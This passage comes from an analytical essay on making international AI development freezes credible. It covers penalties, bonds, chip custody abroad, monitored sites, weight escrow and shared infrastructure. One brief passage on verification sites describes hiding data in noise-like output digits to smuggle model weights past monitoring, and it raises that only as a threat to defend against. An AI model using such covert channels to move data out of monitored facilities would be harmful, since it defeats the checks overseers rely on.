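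The participants were also warier than the theory predicts. Where initial trust was low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at stakes that should have led them to cooperate. Real negotiators may do better than students paired at random, but I wouldn't count on one well-chosen gesture to establish trust between rivals.

Another problem is that nobody can observe the 15 or the 100. The difference between them may be due to patience, since a government that cares mainly about this year gets little from a deal that pays off in three years. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, modelled a state that knows neither its rival's goals nor how far ahead the rival is looking. Such a state has trouble telling how costly the rival's signal was, and so how much to infer from it.

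### From the prize to the penalty

The penalty has to match what the cheat gains, which may differ from what the victim loses. In the example, A gains 100 by cheating and B loses 90, so a penalty of 90 would leave A 10 ahead, even though it might look fair. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, also argue that fairness is irrelevant to whether a punishment deters, and they apply this to treaties in general.

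They also show that the more a treaty demands, the larger the punishment has to be. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and the punishment for cheating is a return to those tariffs. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even a permanent return to the old tariffs cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. A treaty that froze AI research when it is most productive would be very demanding.

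Some scholars of international law, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, point out that states keep most of their agreements with hardly any enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept this, but think the main reason is that most treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. The SALT II arms agreement, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members broke it repeatedly. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics hindered a response to those it did detect.

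Patell and Guest assume that A always suffers the penalty when it breaks its promise. The naval treaty is a reason to drop that assumption, and the following arithmetic extends their model to do so. If A expects to be penalized only with probability q, the average penalty is q × m, so m has to be at least V/q. With a prize of 100 and an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty has to be at least 200.

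The penalty needed also depends on whether the response comes in time to deny A the prize. If it does, A can win the prize by cheating only if the cheating goes undetected, so the penalty can be smaller.

| Chance that a breach brings a response | Penalty needed if A keeps the prize anyway | Penalty needed if the response denies A the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 75% | 133 | 33 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
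| 25% | 400 | 300 |

Once inspectors can make false accusations, the penalty can't be arbitrarily large, because a state that keeps its word may still have to pay it. If inspectors catch half of all breaches but also accuse an honest state one time in ten, cheating raises the chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points, so the penalty has to be 250 to deter it. An honest A then expects to lose a tenth of that, or 25, which is still less than the 30 it would lose in a war. If the false accusation rate is 15 percent, the penalty has to be about 286, and A's expected loss rises to about 43, so it will refuse to sign. No penalty is then both large enough to deter cheating and small enough for an honest state to accept. Drafters may therefore gain more from improving inspections than from raising the penalty.

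### When the prize grows

Suppose A posts a bond of 60 when breaking the promise would gain it 50, and that gain grows steadily to 100 over the two years before the trigger fires. A can then forfeit the bond and still come out 40 ahead. The bond is already too small after about five months. B can work this out on the day of signing, so the bond shouldn't reassure B even then.

Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. B must be able to infer from a signal how A will behave once A is far stronger, and an incentive must still be large by the standards of that future. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces preventive war to the same problem. Large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war because a state that is about to become much stronger cannot easily make a credible promise not to exploit its strength. Yoder argues that growing power instead makes threats more credible,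 since a rising state that threatens to fight will probably be even more willing to fight later.

The penalty may shrink as the prize grows. If powerful AI makes A much richer, a sum that once seemed ruinous may seem trivial. Other governments may also lose their means of punishing A. Governments hold each other to account mostly through future dealings, which a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need.

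The drafters could ask for a bond of 100 at the start, but A may find it hard to justify posting twice the present value of cheating. Patell and Guest suggest the amount could grow with A's economy instead. But each top-up would be another promise, and a government that had decided to cheat would presumably stop paying. The treaty would have to treat a missed payment as a breach, and the bond already posted would have to exceed the prize at that date.

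### When the government changes

The type shift problem is that a sincere state may not stay sincere. New people take office, and the same people may change their minds once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest add a probability p that a sincere A becomes insincere between its signal and its last decision. B expects to lose p × V<sub>B</sub> if it holds back and c if it attacks, so it holds back only if p ≤ c/V<sub>B</sub>, which is 30/90, or one third.

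A long deferral makes this condition harder to satisfy. If there were a 15 percent chance each year of a shift that nobody later reversed, the chance that one had happened would be about 28 percent after two years and 39 percent after three. B might trust the promise if it expected the trigger next year but reject the same promise if it expected the trigger in four years.

The bound applies only if the changed government would actually break the promise. If the penalty is at least as large as what that government would gain from a breach, it will comply too, and p no longer matters. Suppose today's ministers would gain 70 from a breach and a more ambitious successor would gain 100. A penalty of 80 would deter today's ministers but not the successor. Drafters therefore need to set the penalty high enough to deter the most tempted government that could plausibly hold office when the trigger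 fires.

### How a rival's doubts help

All of this suggests that the penalty must be very large, and Patell and Guest agree that it must be if B is certain that A will gain a lasting decisive advantage and use it against B. But they argue that real rivals are much less certain. B may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that A is on course to get one, or that A would use it against B. B may also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case A's promise only has to last until B catches up.

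To illustrate with made-up probabilities, if B puts each of the three at 60 percent, given the ones before it, B's estimate of the chance that A ends up exploiting B is about 22 percent. That is below one third, so B holds back even without a signal from A. If B puts each at 80 percent, the estimate rises to 51 percent and B attacks. A can prevent this by lowering B's estimate of the last probability, that A would use its advantage, from 80 to about 52 percent. A penalty of 60 might do that if B thought it would restrain many, though not all, of the governments that might be running A.

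This is a fair reply for the period around signing. It will probably be weaker at the trigger, because the drafters chose a milestone that shows the dangerous capability is arriving, and B's first two doubts will fade as it arrives. B's doubts also affect only what it takes to reassure B, not A's temptation, which depends on what A believes the prize is worth.

### Two promises instead of one

In Patell and Guest's game, one state makes a promise and another decides whether to go to war over it. In a deferred AI commitment, both states make promises, and if the agreement fails they are more likely to resume racing than to start a war. Patell and Guest leave the two-sided case to future research, though they suspect that states that bind themselves jointly may have stronger mechanisms available.

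The change first affects the value of c. In the game, A accepts a heavy penalty because refusing would lead to a war in which it loses 30. If refusing only means that the race continues, c becomes what A would lose by racing instead of signing. If A is ahead and expects to win, c may be close to zero or even negative, and A would then reject any penalty large enough to bind it.

A sincere state also has a motive to cheat that the game leaves out, which is fear that the other state will cheat. Suppose A would lose 90 if it kept the freeze while B broke it, and could avoid this loss by breaking the freeze too. If A puts the chance of B cheating at 40 percent, it loses 36 on average by complying. The penalty on A must then be at least 36 to keep it in the freeze, even though A has no wish to dominate anyone. A large enough penalty on B would also help, by making A less afraid that B will cheat.

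Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch a simple version of the two-sided problem, in which two states can stay in an agreement or restart the race. The first to defect improves its chance of winning, but both lose the safety the agreement gave them. This suggests a way to estimate the prize for defecting. If winning is worth 500 to A and a head start raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the head start is worth 100. If the renewed race brings a risk of catastrophe that A counts as a loss of 30, the net prize is 70. A treaty that left the first defector with a smaller head start would need a smaller penalty.

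The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower in more detail. Each state chooses whether to join and pays to monitor the other. If one state secretly advances, the other punishes it by resuming development, which works only if the punishing state detects the advance in time. Even then, both states could still race, so a workable agreement doesn't guarantee that they will reach it.

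Gan also finds that a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Computing capacity keeps growing while research stands still, so a state that cheats in the second year can move faster than one that cheats in the first. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months. Deterring a breach therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the outset, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Gan presents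 these figures as illustrations, not as estimates for any real country.

A penalty large enough on the first day of a freeze could therefore become too small even if the prize never changed. If the chance of catching a breach in time fell from 50 to 25 percent, the required penalty would rise from 100 to 300. A and B's freeze has this weakness because it limits the compute they may give to AI-run research but not the number of chips they may buy.

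## Placing chips or model weights with a third party

A and B could also give a third party custody of some of their assets, such as chips. The third party could withhold, seize or destroy a state's assets if that state broke its promise. Patell and Guest treat this as a reducible cost, so the assets have to be worth at least as much to the state as cheating is.

### What to deposit

Money is the simplest deposit, but a government gets little use from money in someone else's account and will want a date for its return. Patell and Guest point out that a government planning to cheat can wait until it has the money back. They suggest a deposit that the owner can keep using and so never needs back. A state could house a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and still use them over the internet to train and run models. If the state broke its promise, the host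 country could seize or destroy the chips.

Such a deposit costs its owner little at signing beyond the extra expense of running chips abroad. As with tying hands, nearly all of the loss comes only if the owner breaks the commitment. Losing chips also leaves a state with less computing power to cheat with, whereas a government that forfeits $20 billion still has all its data centres.

### Where the chips would go

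*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a neutral data centre run by a third country or an international institution. Both rival states would inspect the hardware, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. The centre would mainly check evidence of compliance without exposing either side's secrets. Harack and colleagues add that states could also run ordinary AI work there, in which case a state that left the agreement would lose those chips.

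They suggest that states gradually raise the share of their computing power on neutral territory, all at the same pace. This would also give each side some early information about the other. Suppose A and B each move a tenth of their chips every three months. If B refuses the fourth transfer, A learns that B is having doubts while most of A's own chips are still at home.

They think construction could start now. The main technical barrier is security, and nobody has publicly shown a robust way to protect such a site against capable states. An owner that fears theft will probably keep its best models at home and send routine work abroad.

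Chinese companies already do a good deal of computing abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech has used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips, or $80,000 a chip. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on chips in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

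Distance is therefore not a major obstacle to training a leading model, but these deals don't yet amount to custody, because the companies rent the chips and their access doesn't depend on any promise about AI. The US government also has more power over the arrangement than a neutral host would, because it can attach conditions to exports of American chips. Tan describes this as leverage it can use only once, since China would respond by relying more on its own chips.

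The rentals were legal under US law when Tan wrote in May 2026. In November, according to the Reuters report on the Shenzhen summit, the US tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those rented abroad, although China had not signed any AI limit it could have broken. A deposit gives its owner a reason to keep a commitment only if keeping it protects the deposit. If China expects to lose access to foreign chips whatever it does, the threat of losing them gives it no reason to honour a freeze.

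### Monitored sites at home

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, proposes a treaty that would leave chips in their owners' countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), provides the full text. Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and gather them in sites that they declare to the treaty's technical body.

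The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

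| | Chips hosted abroad | Monitored sites at home |
|---|---|---|
| Who physically controls the chips | The host country or an international body | The owner's government |
| What happens if the owner cheats | The host can cut the power or seize the chips | The owner can expel the inspectors and keep the chips |
| How others can take the chips away | Persuade the host to act | Sanction or attack the owner |
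| Who might learn the owner's secrets | The host, and anyone who breaks into the site | The inspectors |

The MIRI text also relies on force. Under *Article XV*, the withdrawal clause in its online version, a state that has quit the treaty can face "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence of work on superintelligence. Gathering chips in declared sites would make such action easier, but other governments would still have to be willing to attack a major power.

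Foreign hosting needs a register of this kind too, because nobody can calculate the share of a state's chips that is abroad without knowing how many are at home. If A declares a million chips and hosts 700,000 of them abroad, the share abroad appears to be 70 percent, but it is actually 47 percent if A has hidden another 500,000 at home.

MIRI's plan allows some foreign hosting. Under the notes to *Article VI*, on chip production, states outside the treaty could remotely use monitored chips in member states, though members could ban this if necessary. Members could then withhold access from a state that refuses to join, but the arrangement would give them nothing to withhold from one another.

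### What share has to go abroad

Suppose a share *f* of a state's chips is abroad, the host seizes them on the first day of a breach, and the pace of work is proportional to the number of chips. Work that would have taken a month then takes 1/(1 − *f*) months. In the example of A and B, B was about seven weeks from catching up with A at the time of the trigger.

| Share of chips abroad and lost | Time for the remaining work | B's seven weeks become |
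|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 × | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 2 × | 14 weeks |
| 75% | 4 × | 28 weeks |
| 90% | 10 × | 70 weeks |

A delay by the host would undo much of this. If B works at full speed for five weeks before it loses 90 percent of its chips, the remaining work takes 20 weeks instead of two, and B catches up after 25 weeks instead of 70.

The table also compares B with a state that puts all its chips into the race, but in normal times most of a state's chips may be used to answer customers' questions. Suppose B has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 of them for research. It hosts half of its chips abroad, breaks the freeze and loses that half. If it then moves all 50,000 remaining chips to research, it has more chips on research than before the breach. B would have to host more than 70 percent of its chips abroad for the loss to cut its research below the old level, and 85 percent for the loss to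 halve it.

A modest deposit could therefore cost B a lot of revenue without slowing its research at all. That revenue still matters, and we can combine the two losses in a simple calculation. Suppose cheating is worth 100 to B with all its chips and proportionally less with fewer, while peaceful use of all its chips is worth 80. If B cheats and loses a share *f* of its chips, it gains 100 × (1 − *f*) and forfeits 80 × *f*. These are equal when *f* is 100/180, or about 56 percent, so deterring B requires keeping at least that share of its chips abroad.

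That assumes the hosts would certainly seize the chips. If they would do so only 70 percent of the time, and B would win the full 100 the rest of the time, the share of chips held abroad has to be 79 percent. If they would do so less than 56 percent of the time, even sending every chip abroad wouldn't be enough.

### Who may seize the chips, and on what evidence

The host government can act fastest because its police can reach the building. Harack and colleagues note that a host can always take a site by force, even one that another state guards like an embassy. A treaty can specify when the host should act but can't physically stop it from acting at other times.

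The rival state has the strongest motive to punish a breach, but it may also want to cripple its competitor when no breach has occurred. Harack and colleagues suggest that, at a shared verification site, each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers to protect its secrets. If B had that right over A's main deposit, A would want the same right over B's.

B's motive to accuse A also depends on what happens to the forfeited chips. If B received them, it would profit from a successful false accusation. Destroying them would remove that profit, though B might still want A weakened. It would probably be best to cut power to the chips first and destroy them only after a finding of breach, so that an innocent owner would lose only some computing time.

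Evidence of cheating is harder to obtain, because a state that wants to cheat will do it outside the custodian's building. *Article X* of the MIRI treaty counts the members' own intelligence gathering as a key source of information. A host may therefore have to rely largely on B's word to decide whether A has cheated, and B may be unwilling to reveal how it knows.

The treaty could at least specify what happens if nobody can agree. Patell and Guest explain that under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could report serious non-performance to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Under a custody treaty, the chips could likewise lose power ten days after a formal complaint unless a panel voted to keep it on. To discourage frivolous complaints, the treaty could also suspend the accuser's deposit for the same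 period, although this would make honest accusers hesitate too.

### When the deposit comes back

Chips in daily use can stay abroad for as long as the freeze lasts, but the freeze will presumably end one day, and a government may want to leave sooner. Past treaties offer little help with planning for the end of a freeze. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set out particular conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mainly dealt with a state that wanted to leave before the goal had been reached.

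Finke recommends that a limit on AI training run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers who are confident the limit will expire can prepare for that. Returning the deposits on the same date would make this worse, because both states would get their chips back just as they were getting ready to race.

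Patell and Guest suggest returning a deposit only well after its owner reaches an agreed AI milestone. Rivals could use the interval to negotiate or catch up. This rule would suit a deposit of money better than a return date fixed at signing, but the owner could still cheat once the interval ended.

If a government can lawfully withdraw and collect its chips, custody penalises only governments that cheat without giving notice. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. *Article XV* requires 12 months' notice. By the end of that period, the departing state must have placed its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under approved control or made them permanently inoperable.

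A state that obeys the MIRI rule cannot profit by leaving the agreement. Many governments would probably refuse to sign for that reason, and Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty. Finke's rule is easier to accept, but it lets a state recover its deposit just when it has the most reason to leave.

The treaty could reach a workable compromise by treating the two deposits together. Suppose A gives notice and gets its chips back after four months while B's stay abroad. B might need a year to replace a very large site, since Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt site. If the custodian instead returned both states' chips in equal monthly shares after the notice period, neither would have to build replacements, though A would still have any lead it started with.

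### Why model weights make a weaker deposit

Giving a custodian a copy of a model's weights does not take them away from the owner. A could send its weights abroad and still run the same model at home. By contrast, when Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, the uranium left Iran. Weights are therefore less suited to custody than their high training cost and small size might suggest.

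Encryption could prevent this if it let only particular chips in the custodian's data centre use the weights. Harack and colleagues describe a system that uses two keys, one for each side, to encrypt everything leaving a data centre, so neither side can read the files alone. A neutral party could hold a third key and withhold it after a breach. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* lists compulsory encryption of exported weights among the rules chips might one day enforce.

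The protection would have to be in place before training began, because one readable copy from an earlier stage would undo it. Both states would also have to inspect the hardware and control everything that left the building. Harack and colleagues warn that an owner could hide data in parts of the output that look like noise, such as the last digits of numbers. Limiting total output would slow this down. If the weights fill a terabyte and the owner can smuggle out a gigabyte a day, copying all of them out would take nearly three years.

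If the model already exists, A could instead destroy every copy except the custodian's. B would then need proof that no other copy survived, and wiping A's declared drives wouldn't prove that. Patell and Guest note that ruling out unknown AI systems might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across a country. A hidden copy is useless without chips to run it on, so B would have to count A's chips anyway.

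A third arrangement would work even if A kept a copy of its weights. The custodian could threaten to give the weights to B if A broke the freeze, and A would then lose its exclusive use of the model. Harack and colleagues discuss a related idea for algorithms, in which an owner registers a cryptographic fingerprint of its code and must publish the code if certain conditions are met. Others can use the fingerprint to check that the published code matches what was registered.

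This threat would restrain a leader more than a follower, because the leader may not want the follower's model. Carrying it out would also give more parties a powerful model at the start of a renewed race, so a custodian might well hesitate. And the deposited weights would soon be outdated. If research runs at five times its old pace, ten weeks bring about as much progress as a year used to, so A would have to keep depositing new weights, and B would need some way to check them.

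### What happened to Russia's reserves

No state has yet deposited chips to guarantee an AI promise, but governments have long kept money abroad. Russia's central bank had about $630 billion in reserves when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within four days, the European Union, the United States and several allies banned dealings with the bank. Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said in March that the country could no longer use about $300 billion of its reserves. About €210 billion of this was in the EU, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels.

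The exposure did not prevent the invasion. But Russia had not offered the money as a pledge, and Western governments had not clearly threatened to block it. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said afterwards that nobody who predicted sanctions had expected this one. A surprise penalty can't deter, so the case is only weak evidence that a forfeiture both sides had written into a treaty would fail to deter.

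Russia had also made itself less vulnerable. After it was sanctioned for annexing Crimea in 2014, it cut its dollar holdings and bought Chinese yuan and gold, which it kept at home. By 2022, yuan and gold made up more than a third of its reserves. High energy prices then gave it a current account surplus of over $220 billion that year, about three quarters as much as the 2022 sanctions had frozen. A state that expects to get rich by breaching a commitment can likewise tolerate a large loss.

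Western governments found it easier to block Russia's reserves than to take them. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and repay the loans from the income the assets earned. In December 2025 EU leaders considered a loan based on the assets themselves, but Belgium feared that it would be liable if Russia won them back in court, and the leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Until that month, all member states had to agree every six months to renew the EU's block, so any one of them could have released the money. The EU then adopted a longer-lasting ban by majority vote. Drafters of a custody treaty should require a fresh decision to release a deposit, rather than repeated decisions to keep holding it.

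Other depositors seem to have become warier of holding reserves abroad. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold each year from 2022 to 2024, roughly twice their annual average over the previous decade, and no foreign government can block gold in a country's own vaults. But inflation probably explains some of the buying, and there was no general flight from Europe, since the euro's share of the world's reserves stayed at about a fifth.

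An AI power that feared arbitrary seizure would likewise prefer to keep its chips at home, and one planning a breach would try to bring them back first. Custody can therefore also give early warning of a breach. Under a rule like MIRI's, which requires notice and approval for every transfer, the other side would see an unexplained request to move chips home before the breach began.

### Will the deposit keep up with the prize?

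Powerful AI could make a sum of money look trivial, so Patell and Guest speculate that states could instead deposit things AI wouldn't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips are a more practical deposit, since they probably become more valuable as AI does.

Suppose the prize for cheating triples to 300 in the example where B needed 56 percent of its chips abroad. The required share rises to 79 percent if the chips' peaceful value stays at 80, but doesn't change if that value triples too. A cash deposit of fixed size lacks this protection because its value doesn't rise with the prize.

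But if the number of chips held abroad is fixed, their share of B's computing power can fall. If B has half of its 100,000 chips abroad and buys another 100,000 for use at home, the share falls to 25 percent. Upgrades have a similar effect. If B keeps 50,000 old chips abroad and replaces the 50,000 at home with chips that are twice as fast, only a third of its computing power is still in custody. The treaty would have to set the deposit as a share of total computing power and require B to send new chips abroad in the same proportion. B could refuse, as it could refuse to top up a bond, but its refusal would warn A, and the custodian would still have the earlier chips.

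### Can the owner take the chips back or pressure the host?

A state that has gained a large military advantage might recapture its deposit by force. Patell and Guest reply that the custodian could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the breach, so the state would have to strike its main victim and the custodian at the same time. They call this a partial mitigation. It would work better if staff at the site could destroy the chips by hand, because an attacker with powerful AI might be able to block a command sent over a network.

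Pressure on the host may be the more likely danger. Tan reports that the Southeast Asian data centre market should exceed $30 billion by 2030, and that large US cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A government that destroyed a customer's chips would damage an industry it had worked to attract. The host might also depend on the owner for trade or military protection. The treaty could compensate hosts for lost business, but that would do little to replace the owner's military protection.

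The host could also abuse its position. Harack and colleagues argue that a neutral data centre would give its host little power, but they are discussing sites that only check compliance. A country that held half of a superpower's chips could demand a great deal in return for keeping them running. Harack and colleagues suggest using several sites in different countries so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening to shut one down.

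Several hosts would also make punishment more dependable, provided each could act alone. Suppose A divides its deposit equally among four countries, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of seizing its share after a breach. A would still expect to lose 70 percent of the deposit, the same as with one host, but its chance of losing nothing would fall from 30 percent to less than 1 percent. If all four had to agree before any could act, the chance of any seizure would be only 24 percent.

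The four decisions would be less independent in practice, because A could threaten every host with the same tariffs. A and B would need to choose hosts that depend on different powers, and each would probably object to the other's allies. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up this much sovereignty today. A small first transfer would be easier to accept, but it would do little to slow a breakout while the hosted share remained small.

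## Building infrastructure that neither side can run alone

A custodian may be reluctant to punish a powerful state for breaking a promise to somebody else. A and B could avoid relying on a custodian by building systems that neither can run alone. If B then broke the freeze, A could stop part of B's work without asking a third country to act.

### Exchanging hostages

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled the old practice of exchanging hostages, which suited rulers who distrusted each other and had no court to enforce a bargain. Two partners can get a similar effect by tearing a treasure map in half, or by having one carry the gun and the other the ammunition. Schelling suggested that parties might add such arrangements to an agreement solely to make it dangerous to stop cooperating.

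He also saw a weakness in giving hostages, since a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he is fond of her. B would similarly doubt that A valued a joint laboratory that A's government opened with great ceremony and rarely used. A data centre that handled much of A's commercial AI work would be more convincing, because B could see how heavily A's companies relied on it.

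Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to companies. A supplier that builds special equipment for one customer will lose money if the customer cancels, so it offers a better price to a customer who provides a hostage, something the customer would lose by cancelling. But if the supplier wants the hostage for itself, it has a reason to provoke or invent a breach. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, therefore advises a king who loves two daughters equally to send the ugly one as a hostage. By the same logic, A should prefer giving B half of a decryption key to giving it a building full of chips, because B could withhold its half to stop A's work but couldn't use it for its own purposes.

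Companies can also sell to each other, with each keeping its own special equipment. Neither hands over a hostage, but both would have idle equipment if the trade ended. In Williamson's example, each company charges 2 for its product, which costs 1 to make once the equipment is in place. The resale price of the product a company buys depends on demand.

| Resale price | Gain from continuing if the company only buys | Gain if it buys and sells |
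|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Just under 2 | Just under 0 | Just under 1 |
| 0 | −2 | −1 |

In the middle case, a company that only buys would cancel to avoid a tiny loss, even though its supplier would lose 1. A company would continue if cancelling also meant losing its own sales. If the resale price is zero, the company would cancel under both arrangements. A government will likewise give up a shared system if the prize for doing so is large enough.

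Both sides also need similar amounts at stake. If one company had kept general-purpose equipment and spent 1.5 on production, it would cancel whenever the resale price fell below 1.5, but its partner would want to carry on until the price fell below 1.

### Why the construction bill doesn't bind

The table leaves out the cost of the special equipment because that cost is sunk, as the cost of building a joint data centre would be.

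Suppose A and B each spend 40 on such a site. Once it is running, it is worth 50 a year more to each of them than the next best arrangement, and either would need two and a half years to replace it. B has already spent the 40, so that doesn't affect whether it breaks the freeze. Breaking it would gain B 100 but lose it the site, at 50 a year for two and a half years, or 125. B therefore keeps the freeze.

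The 125 is a tied-hands cost, and its size depends on how long B would take to replace the site. If B could replace it in a year, B would lose only 50 by cheating, and cheating would be worthwhile even if the site had cost 400 to build.

### What the two states could share

In a joint data centre, each state might own half of the chips, and the chips would run only while both states supplied their parts of a key. Alternatively, one state could run the power supply and the other the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point.

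Cutting the power to the whole site, though, would also stop A's own chips, so A might ignore a small breach. Separate keys for the two halves would let A stop only B's chips, but B would presumably retaliate, and both would then race with fewer chips.

A might also misuse its power over the site. If A were planning its own breakout, it could stop B's half, accuse B of cheating, and race ahead with the chips it had at home. Each side would therefore want the other to have at least as many chips at the site as it had there itself.

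According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), both states would also need confidence that none of the many companies in the supply chain had put hidden weaknesses into the chips, and gaining that confidence might take years of collaboration. If the trigger could fire six months after signing, A and B would have to start work on the site well before they signed.

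Other kinds of dependence need less construction. A could rely on B for chips, components or raw materials, or for the engineers who maintain its chip factories. Developers in both countries could also share services, such as a joint centre for testing the security of new models. The threat of losing access to the centre would do little to deter either state from breaking its commitment if that state could quickly set up its own.

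### The dependence that already exists

The supply chain for AI chips already makes many countries dependent on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that probably nobody will be able to for some years.

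Since 2022, the United States has used its influence over this chain to restrict China's access to advanced chips. China has a comparable hold over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and Tan puts its share of magnet manufacturing at 93 percent.

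In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including two critical for high-performance magnets. The following month, Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. In September, the US extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of companies on its restricted list. China responded in October with controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, on foreign products made with Chinese material.

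After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, both governments suspended their newest measures for a year. On November 9, 2026, China extended its suspension to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The US extended its own to the same date (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The Chinese licences of April 2025 remain in force. A separate Chinese suspension runs until January 27, and Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) links it to gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

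The matching dates look much like an exchange of hostages. Each government has shown that it can hurt the other, and each is holding back as long as the other does. But they are bargaining over trade, and neither has offered to keep supplies flowing in return for restraint in AI.

Chip sales have been just as unsettled. In January 2026, the US began to consider licences for Nvidia's powerful H200 chip case by case. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the US so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. More Chinese buyers obtained licences, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

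Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipments. She gave no reason, but the US had issued new export rules the day before.

### How fast a cut-off hurts

The chips that Nvidia had already delivered kept working after Kress's announcement. A state that loses its supply of new chips loses computing power only as the old ones wear out or become obsolete, which usually takes a few years.

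Suppose B has 100,000 chips, retires 20,000 a year and buys all the replacements from A. In one version of the treaty, all the chips are in B's own data centres, and A responds to a breach by refusing to sell more. In the other, half the chips are at a joint site, and A responds by withholding its part of the key. To separate the effect of withholding the key from that of refusing sales, assume that B can still replace the chips in its own data centres in the second version.

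| Time since the cut-off | Working chips if A stops sales | Working chips if A stops the joint site |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 7 weeks | About 97,300 | 50,000 |
| 1 year | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| 2.5 years | 50,000 | 50,000 |

At the trigger, B was about seven weeks from catching up with A. Stopping sales would delay B by less than a day, while stopping the joint site would delay it by seven weeks.

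For a longer project, losing replacement chips would do more harm than losing the joint site. Without replacements, B's chips could do only two and a half years' worth of work at the present rate before the last of them retired. A project that needed three years of work at that rate would never finish, whereas stopping the joint site would stretch it to six years. Losing new supply also hurts sooner if rivals are expanding. If A doubled its 100,000 chips within a year, B's remaining 80,000 would be only 40 percent of A's total.

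The drafters have to compare how quickly a cut-off would take effect with the breakout time. Automated research shortens the breakout time, so a ban on chip sales that would have been a serious threat at signing may be nearly useless by the time the commitment is triggered.

Materials and spare parts fall in between. Ford ran short of magnets within weeks, but a company with a year's supply would have had a year to find another source. B can't stockpile keys that expire every hour unless it can predict them.

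Fast cut-offs are also riskier, because a mistaken accusation or a technical fault could stop hospitals and banks along with research. A and B could reduce this risk by keeping research in separate halls and stopping those first. They would then have to check that nobody was doing research in the other halls.

### The International Space Station

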